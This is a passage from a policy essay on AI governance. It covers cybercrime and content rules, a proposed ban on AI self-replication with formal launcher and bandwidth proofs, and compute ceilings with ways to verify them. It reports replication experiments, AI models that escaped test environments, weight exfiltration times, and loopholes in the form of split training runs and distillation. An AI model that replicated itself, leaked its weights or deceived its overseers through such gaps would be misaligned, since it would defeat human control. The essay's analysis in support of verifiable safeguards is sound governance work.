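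So the convention is better evidence of what a large majority would accept than of what rivals can agree on. States adopted the text by consensus, but Russia plans to ratify it with reservations. After talks in January 2026, Tennant reported for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime that the United States was still reviewing its position. By August 2026 the convention had 81 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

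States are already arguing about content again. The General Assembly has ordered talks on a supplementary protocol, with the first session due in January 2027. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that Russia's draft would add extremism and crimes involving AI, while the United States calls the talks premature. Brazil supports a protocol but warns against including offences that lack international consensus. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes the January session as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

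### Chinese and American rules for AI output

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) names disagreement over values as one of the obstacles to cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries' domestic rules on AI output show how far apart their values are.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as pornography and ethnic hatred. In February 2024, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is violations of core socialist values. Developers must keep a bank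 of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another set of at least 300, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The 5 percent limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model avoid politics altogether. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

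Reviewers still have to decide which answers are acceptable, so the test is less exact than its numbers make it look. A model could also pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it opposes, so it takes a side in an American political dispute while requiring neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their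 procurement policies. Vendors can show compliance largely through documentation, and the United States has no equivalent of the Chinese pass marks.

If a user asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, a Chinese reviewer would very likely expect a refusal or the official account, while an American agency would expect a full historical answer. But a developer can sell one version in China and another to the US government, and neither country needs the other's consent. A safety agreement can therefore leave much of the disagreement about political content unsettled. Chinese and American regulators would also agree about many items on the Chinese list, such as ethnic hatred and the exposure of private data, even if they drew the lines differently.

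This separation works less well for content that crosses borders, which is the focus of the Russian and Chinese idea of information security. Anyone can download an open model and run it in another country. A government that regards foreign political content as an attack will not be satisfied with controlling only domestic services.

### Which content rules rivals share

Whether states accept a rule depends on more than how exact it is. A list of forbidden political phrases is exact, and engineers could prove that a filter blocks every phrase on it, but the United States would never agree to the list. A filter that blocks copies of known child abuse images is just as exact, and governments with very different politics would accept it. Neither filter would catch new wording or new images.

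A more useful distinction is between safety limits and speech norms. A safety limit forbids output because it directly injures someone or helps a reader to do so, while a speech norm forbids it because of what readers may come to believe. An official can recognise an abuse image without deciding whether a government is legitimate, but usually has to decide that to recognise "extremism" or a threat to "social stability", and rival governments will decide differently. The distinction is less clear for terrorism, because nearly every state punishes help with an attack but states often disagree about who is a terrorist.

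Governments must also be willing to give up the conduct themselves. No state claims a right to distribute child abuse images, but in 2017 several states refused to spell out the law on cyber operations that their own forces might carry out or face.

Lists of proposed AI safety rules often include bans on weapons help, impersonation and manipulation, all of which restrict what a model may write. A ban on instructions for making a nerve agent is clearly a safety rule, because the danger does not depend on the reader's politics. Banning manipulation is much closer to regulating acceptable speech. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's definition of information war includes "psychologically manipulating masses of the population" to destabilise a state. Moscow could sign a ban on manipulative AI and apply it to American-funded news in Russian, while Washington applied it to Russian influence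 campaigns.

Impersonation is easier to define, because whether a message came from the person it names is a question of fact. States could require AI services to attach a digital label to everything they produce, and engineers could try to prove that the labelling software never lets an unlabelled message through. Users could still remove the labels. The rule would also have to cover government agencies, or it would miss the influence campaigns that rivals complain about most. An agency that runs fake accounts would then have to stop using them or secretly break the agreement.

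## A ban on AI systems copying themselves

A ban on autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval, would raise fewer political disputes than a rule about what AI systems may write. Operators can normally stop a harmful system by switching it off, but this fails once copies are running on machines they do not control. Neither the United States nor China would gain from losing control in this way. Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed such a ban in 2024, but governments have not yet agreed on one.

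### From Beijing to the Global Call

The proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Bengio in Montreal and Russell in California. The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton also took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The outcome was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five red lines, or behaviours that an agreement would forbid outright:

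- Self-copying and self-improvement: a system should be incapable of either without "explicit human approval and assistance".
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
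- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ban on copying extends to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a system could not avoid it by training a successor. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. They could do this with "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", but the statement also accepts rigorous testing, so a developer could comply without a proof. Bengio and Russell also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which appeared two months after the statement.

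The Chinese signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The day after the discussions, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but this did not commit China to anything.

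Later Dialogues went into more detail about evidence. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, calls testing too coarse to guarantee that advanced systems are safe. Above certain capability levels, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check one another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards. The 2026 London meeting concentrated on more immediate threats. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and includes loss of control among future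 challenges.

Meanwhile, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society had taken the idea to the United Nations. In September 2025 they launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhipu has also signed it, under its new name, Z.ai. The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". One of their examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation, though they do not endorse any particular line.

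The organisers hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would then lead to treaty talks by the end of the year. Governments have moved more slowly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level.

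In September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). More than 20 leaders backed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and asked for mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the Global Call's two lead organisations helped to write, welcomed this but still urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November and affirms a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. As of early December, less than a month before the deadline, governments have no binding agreement on red lines.

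### Tests of a good red line

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Russell and other members of an expert council, sets out three properties a red line should have. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violations should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply the same way everywhere and at all times. The paper's first example of a red line is "No self-replication".

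Self-copying does well on clarity because each running copy occupies particular machines and engineers can count the copies. Weapons advice is much harder to define because its effect depends on what the user already knows and intends, as the article acknowledges. Self-copying also does well on universality because copying a file is the same act in every country. Defamation and discrimination, which are also on the list, do worse because their legal definitions vary between countries.

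The case that self-copying is obviously unacceptable is weaker. A copy does no harm merely by existing, and people copy software all the time. The article justifies the ban on the grounds that self-replication undermines human control, especially if the copies evade attempts to shut them down. A copy is therefore unacceptable because it was made without permission, so the rule needs a clear definition of permission.

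*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI website, describes a way to make such definitions more precise. Negotiators first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through the cases in between until little ambiguity remains. For self-copying, an acceptable case is an operator starting a thousand copies of a model for the busiest hour of the day, and an unacceptable one is a system installing itself on a stranger's computer. A case in between is an AI agent that starts ten copies of itself to finish a task faster, when its user approved the task but never thought about copies. Agents commonly divide work this way, so the negotiators would have to decide whether approving a task also approves the copies.

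The same post suggests that self-copying "might be more amenable" to a technical definition than power seeking, because self-copying consists of identifiable actions and outcomes. The post expresses doubt that anyone can easily distinguish an undue increase in power from a system gathering the computing resources it needs for a harmless job.

### What AI systems can already do

The Beijing statement and the Global Call's example both concern what a system is *able* to do. The rule in the World Economic Forum article restricts the act itself, forbidding systems to copy themselves autonomously. Evaluations of replication ability show how much this difference matters.

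In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a downloadable model from Meta had made a separate working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90 percent. The computer in these trials already held the models' files, so the models did not have to get past any security. One of the researchers, Xudong Pan, later signed the Shanghai statement. In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat.

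Those models are now old. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic on cheap consumer devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from Z.ai, completed the whole process in simplified evaluations, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought the copies might take days to double in number but would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point of control. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

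Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control ran elsewhere. This objection also matters for a treaty. The Beijing wording would not forbid a large model in a data centre from installing a smaller, weaker one on a household device, because the smaller model is neither an exact copy nor a system "of similar or greater abilities". The smaller model might still be just as hard to switch off.

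A ban on the ability to self-copy already looks difficult to keep. Under the Global Call's example wording, Z.ai arguably could not have released GLM-5.2, although it signed the Call. Z.ai could reply that the model replicated only in simplified tests. Both positions are reasonable, because a model that can copy itself on an unprotected computer may be unable to do so on a well-protected one. The word "able" is ambiguous unless the ban specifies the environment. A ban on the act of copying avoids this problem and lets developers comply by securing the machines.

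### The ban as a formal property

A ban on the act can take a simple form: every running copy is on an authorised list, at all times. Let R(t) be the set of copies running at time t, and A(t) the set of copies that the list allows at that time. The specification is then:

*For every time t, R(t) ⊆ A(t).*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An entry on the list would identify a program by a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It would also name the machines the program may run on, give an expiry date and carry an authorised person's signature.

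Suppose that only one small program, the launcher, can start anything on these machines. Engineers can then prove the property by induction. At the beginning nothing is running, so the property holds. After that, only four kinds of event can change either set:

- Starting a copy keeps the property true if the launcher first checks that the copy is on the list.
- Stopping a copy cannot make the property false.
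- Adding an entry cannot make it false either.
- Removing an entry, or letting it expire, could leave an unlisted copy running. The launcher must therefore stop the copy first and remove the entry afterwards.

If the launcher did the last two steps in the wrong order, the property would be false for a fraction of a second, and the proof would fail. Testers could easily miss such a brief error.

The launcher refuses to run anything that is not on the list, including altered copies of a model, much as the chips that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would refuse any program without a proof. It therefore does not have to recognise copies, which would be difficult because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. But a listed program might run other programs that it receives as data, and a copy could start that way without being checked. The check would have to cover whatever such programs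 load. The list would also burden researchers, who may change their models many times a day and would need a new entry each time.

None of these steps depends on how the model works. The launcher is ordinary software that people can design to be simple, and the theorem covers every request a model could make, so the guarantee is the same whether the model is hostile or harmless.

Proving that a model will never *try* to copy itself is a very different problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of trying that applies to billions of learned numbers. The OECD.AI post asks whether developers could prove that today's language models will stay within a red line and answers "probably they cannot". One reason is that the models' internal workings are opaque. Another is that a successful analysis would probably show that the model *does* cross the line, since models learn by imitating people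 and may pick up something like an urge for self-preservation. The post argues that developers should have to prove compliance anyway, just as regulators require nuclear operators to show that accidents are very unlikely, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. For self-copying, a proof about the machines may be enough, at least while the machines can contain the model. A model that tried to copy itself every second and always failed would satisfy the specification, though its operators should treat those attempts as a serious warning.

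### Keeping the weights inside

The theorem about the launcher covers only machines that have the launcher. If the weights reach an ordinary computer elsewhere, a copy can run there and the list will have no effect. The parties therefore need a second property, which limits how much data can leave.

Blocking the weights themselves would require software that recognises them in every form, including encrypted ones. A limit on the total flow is much easier to prove. Suppose that everything leaving a data centre passes through a gateway that sends at most 1 megabit per second, and that the weights take up 1 terabyte. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it takes at least:

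*8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.*

This holds however capable the model is, because the limit applies to all data. The operators would have three months to notice the leak and cut the connection. The limit must apply to the whole site, since ten such links would reduce the time to about nine days.

The protection is weaker for smaller files. Storing each weight less precisely can often shrink a model to a quarter of its size, which would cut the transfer time from 93 days to 23. A model with 9 billion parameters, at 4 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes and could be transferred out in 10 hours. The limit would therefore work best for the largest models and do little about the small ones Zhou and Freeman warn about, which are the most likely to run on household devices.

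A tight limit also restricts legitimate use. If a word takes 6 bytes and each user receives 40 words a second, 1 megabit per second is enough to serve about 520 people at once. Serving a million people at once would require about 1.9 gigabits per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in about 70 minutes. The operator could instead limit each user to 40 words a second, so that any one user would need about 132 years to receive a terabyte. But this fails if many users combine what they receive, and nobody can prove from the gateway's code that they won't.

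The world model should also include the assumptions that no employee carries out a disk, the building has no undeclared connection, the hardware does what its designers intended, and nobody has stolen the key that signs new entries. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that AI models have escaped from test environments and breached several organisations, so negotiators should not assume that existing data centres meet these conditions. The Venice statement suggested automated checks that the assumptions behind a safety case still hold, with a safe shutdown if they do not. For a list of authorised copies, such a check could stop the launcher from starting anything new when an unknown device appears on the network.

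### Who authorises a copy

A company with a popular model runs thousands of copies, and its software starts and stops them as demand changes, without a person approving each one. Read literally, the Beijing requirement of "explicit human approval and assistance" would outlaw this ordinary practice. A workable treaty would have to accept approval in batches, such as permission to run up to 5,000 copies of a given model at a given site until the end of March.

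Batches are easy to include in the formal property, since each is a large number of entries. But they make the property easy to satisfy without achieving anything, because a state could list every possible program on every machine it owns and the theorem would still be true. An agreement would therefore need rules for the list as well. It could cap the number of copies, require entries to expire within weeks and require two signatures made with keys that no AI system can use. Engineers could state these rules exactly and prove that the launcher enforces them, but not that the people signing had understood what they approved, or that the model had not misled them. The fifth Beijing red line, on deception, is meant to address the risk of the model misleading them, but it is far harder to formalise.

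Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Beijing line does not forbid these copies, because people make them, but no authorised list can keep track of copies on private computers. The parties could exempt these open models, but the ban would then leave out the models that anyone can run without a launcher. Or they could stop developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. China would probably see a limit on publishing as aimed at its own industry, because Chinese companies such as Z.ai release many of their best models openly, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed.

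The hardest case is a model that helps to train its successor. The successor has different weights and may have a different design, so a fingerprint could not identify it as a copy. A model can also pass on much of its ability by writing training examples for another model, without any transfer of weights. The Beijing statement covers this case with the phrase "similar or greater abilities", but the parties would have to agree on how to test abilities, and the result would depend on which tests they chose.

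The authorised list would help a little, because the successor could not run on a covered machine until someone approved it. But AI systems already do part of the work of developing new models, and a person can explicitly approve a training run that an AI system designed, coded and evaluated while contributing almost nothing else. AI Safety Connect now asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can happen safely. It objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and it wants a common threshold that independent bodies can verify. Such a threshold would address a larger danger than self-copying, but nobody has defined it as exactly as R(t) ⊆ A(t).

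### Why rivals might sign or refuse

The narrow ban, on unlisted copies running on declared machines, requires fairly little of either side. Each government could choose who signs its own list, so the two would not have to agree on whose orders an AI system should follow. Chinese experts close to the leadership share the concern about losing control of AI. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned about self-improving AI. At the 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI "under human control" (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*).

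Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, also explains why Beijing might refuse. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy, and China cannot separate evaluations built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington, meanwhile, is little reassured by pledges that outsiders cannot check. Dong proposes starting with verification and letting trust follow, using mathematical proofs about code and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. A proof about a launcher suits this approach well because each country could check it with its own software, without any American test of a model's abilities.

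The records would still be sensitive, because a complete list of running copies would show a rival how much computing capacity a country has and how it is used. Dong suggests using cryptography to protect such secrets. For example, a state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole list and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that every program its launchers had started was on the list, without disclosing the entries or their number. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the launchers were installed and look for undeclared data centres.

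The armed forces and intelligence services would probably object most strongly. Zhou and Freeman compare a self-copying AI system to a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. If a military cyber unit deliberately released such a system into a rival's networks, a human would have approved the copying, and the ban would not clearly apply. The Beijing statement's separate line on cyberattacks might not apply either, because it concerns autonomous attacks. To close the gap, the treaty could require the machine's owner to consent before a copy goes on the list. Several states that would have to accept this requirement refused in 2017 even to spell out how international law applies to their cyber operations.

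## A ceiling on training compute

A ceiling on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). It applies while a system is being made, whereas a ban on self-copying restricts what the finished system does. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, so the count can stand in for capability, which is much harder to measure. It also gives negotiators a number to write into a treaty, like the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

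### Two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, has written out a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, where either could veto a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. The draft sets these limits:

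- Developers may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, show the technical body all the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
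- For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. This covers models made before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, so they chose a low ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already been trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The draft cites the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for settling on a number, but that limit required little sacrifice from the superpowers. It also cites a closer precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

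*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that does not fix a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as methods improve. Developers above it would have to submit to audits, and governments would have to pause any model that the institutes found unacceptably risky. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, but states would have to sign before knowing what the limit is. It also depends on institutes that rivals trust, and when the proposal appeared, China had no official institute, only several institutions that shared the role.

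Two well-known laws have also set compute thresholds, but without banning training runs above them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower thresholds, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

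### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate training compute from two facts about a model: how many parameters it has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them help to predict the next token, and about four help to work out how to correct the prediction. So:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

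For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

*6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence above it | Size of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft US-China treaty, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval by both countries' inspectors | 600 times the threshold |
| Draft US-China treaty, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban | 6 times the threshold |
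| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties | 60 percent of the threshold |
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | 6 percent of the threshold |

The example run would take about 18 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. On 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, it would take about 12 years even at top speed.

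An American and a Chinese engineer would calculate the same figure for training compute whether the training text praised the Communist Party or criticised it. The two governments could therefore agree on a ceiling without settling what AI systems should say or whose orders they should follow. Choosing the ceiling is still political, because it depends on how dangerous each side thinks AI is and whose plans the limit would disrupt.

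As with nuclear yields, the parties also need to agree on how to measure training compute. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token. If the example model used a tenth of them, its training would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP and be legal under the draft. The draft counts both the raw operations and their 16-bit equivalent and uses the higher figure, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

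A developer might also split one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. An exact rule could prevent this by giving every set of weights w a running total T(w):

*T(w) = T(the weights it started from) + operations in the latest run*

*T(w) ≤ 10²⁴*

Even this rule has gaps. A developer could train ten specialised models, each just under the ceiling, and send each question to the most suitable one. Or it could have an older, larger model write the training text for a new one. The new model would gain some of the older model's ability, but its total wouldn't include the operations used to train the older model.

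### What a proof could attest

A proof about training would support a statement of this kind:

*Running program P on data D from starting weights w₀ produces the weights w in at most B operations.*

The operations in a training run are easy to count because training repeats one kind of step many times. Each step takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns slightly different weights. The sizes of the model and the batch determine how many operations a step takes, so engineers could prove an upper bound on the total much as they prove other facts about ordinary programs.

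It is harder to show that these steps produced w. The developer could regularly publish cryptographic fingerprints of the program, the data and the weights, which would keep the contents secret but make any later change to the record detectable. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that each set of weights follows from the one before. A rival would learn only that the model's training compute stayed under the ceiling.

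The obstacle is that proving a long computation in zero knowledge takes far more computation than running it. If the proof took a thousand times as many operations as the training, proving a run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would take 10²⁷ operations, ten times the reporting threshold in the revoked American order.

Repeating only part of the work would be cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a verifier could rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. The chance that 90 random checks all miss the false segments is about 0.95⁹⁰, or 1 percent. But if only one segment is false, 90 checks have a 9 percent chance of finding it. One false segment may be all a developer needs, because it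 could train a model illegally and then swap the weights into an otherwise honest record. The starting weights need a check too, since they could come from a secret earlier run. The parties could require developers to generate them from a public random number. They would also have to agree on how closely a rerun must match, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

Neither method shows that the developer did no other training, so a state could prove that its declared models are legal without disclosing an illegal one. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for enough of the chips' time that too little remains for a violation. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A hidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take up only 4 percent of that if it used the chips at full efficiency, so the data centre would have to account for more than 96 percent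 of its capacity. If the hidden run were spread over a year, the figure would be 99.7 percent.

The authorised list from the ban on self-copying could help enforce this ceiling. The launcher could block any new model that lacked a certificate about its training. An illegal model would then be of little use on the machines the treaty covers, even if nobody had noticed its training.

### How far the methods have got

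*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most thorough assessment. The Oxford-led group concludes that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. The group made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

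Several pieces of that hardware are at the design stage. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor would have to resist tampering by a state that physically possesses it, which is much harder than resisting ordinary hackers.

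A simpler idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In one proposal, 128 chips have fast links to one another but share a link to everything else that is fast enough to send users their answers and too slow for joint training. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is 1.6 × 10¹² bits, which would take more than 18 days at 1 megabit per second, and training normally requires thousands of exchanges. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. But a proof would only have to cover the simple device that controls the link, regardless of what the chips behind it were doing.

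Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The draft treaty takes this approach, which would require developers to give up secrecy. The technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training, and would share information about declared runs with both governments. A limit on compute alone would not require all of this. Scher and colleagues ask for the code partly so that inspectors can confirm that developers use only approved techniques. A compute limit can therefore protect a developer's secrets only if the treaty doesn't also restrict training methods, and there is a strong reason to restrict them.

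### How better methods loosen the ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer training at a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 times as much compute at the start, and after five years what would have taken 243 times as much. After a little over four years, a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what had once taken 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s at full speed could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, and the draft treaty would not require the developer to report the training run.

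A more recent measurement suggests slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold improvement would take about seven years instead of four.

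But Patel and Han trained their models with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the proposed ceiling. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones. The true rate near the ceiling is therefore probably higher than 1.9. The same effect favors a low ceiling, which would weaken more slowly than one set near the largest current runs.

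A treaty could lower the number every year to compensate. At the threefold rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which 16 H100s can perform in about three days. Enforcing it would mean monitoring university laboratories and small companies, and eventually home computers. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either government could block a reduction, and without reductions the ceiling would in effect loosen every year.

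This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on more efficient training. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would cover methods of selecting and generating data as well as algorithms, which matters if most of the gains come from data. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting it would also make the agreement far less exact, because a proof checker can't judge whether a piece of research "advances" AI.

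### Limiting the loss instead

Some developers would prefer to limit a result of training, the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss and argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, OpenAI proposes that each laboratory commit not to pass certain limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's record in reply.

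OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly a compute ceiling might become less restrictive. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. In the units normally used for loss, a fall of 0.022 means that the model gives the correct next token about 2 percent more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 percent more.

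The loss alone does not show how much of this came from better methods. A ceiling would have prevented the improvement if OpenAI only used more compute, but if it found better methods, the ceiling would have become less restrictive much faster than the long-run estimates suggest. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. If so, the rate will not last. But even rare jumps are a problem for a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress.

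A limit on loss would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient, because training would have to stop at the same loss even if a model reached it with less compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls loss a better basis for a limit than compute alone. But Mowshowitz notes that the score also depends on the training data and on how text is divided into tokens, which makes laboratories hard to compare. Rivals would have to agree on the test text and keep it secret from the developers. Even then, a developer could train a model to predict that kind of text badly and everything else well. A low count of operations is harder to fake, at least once the chips are under observation.

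### Compute spent after training and at use

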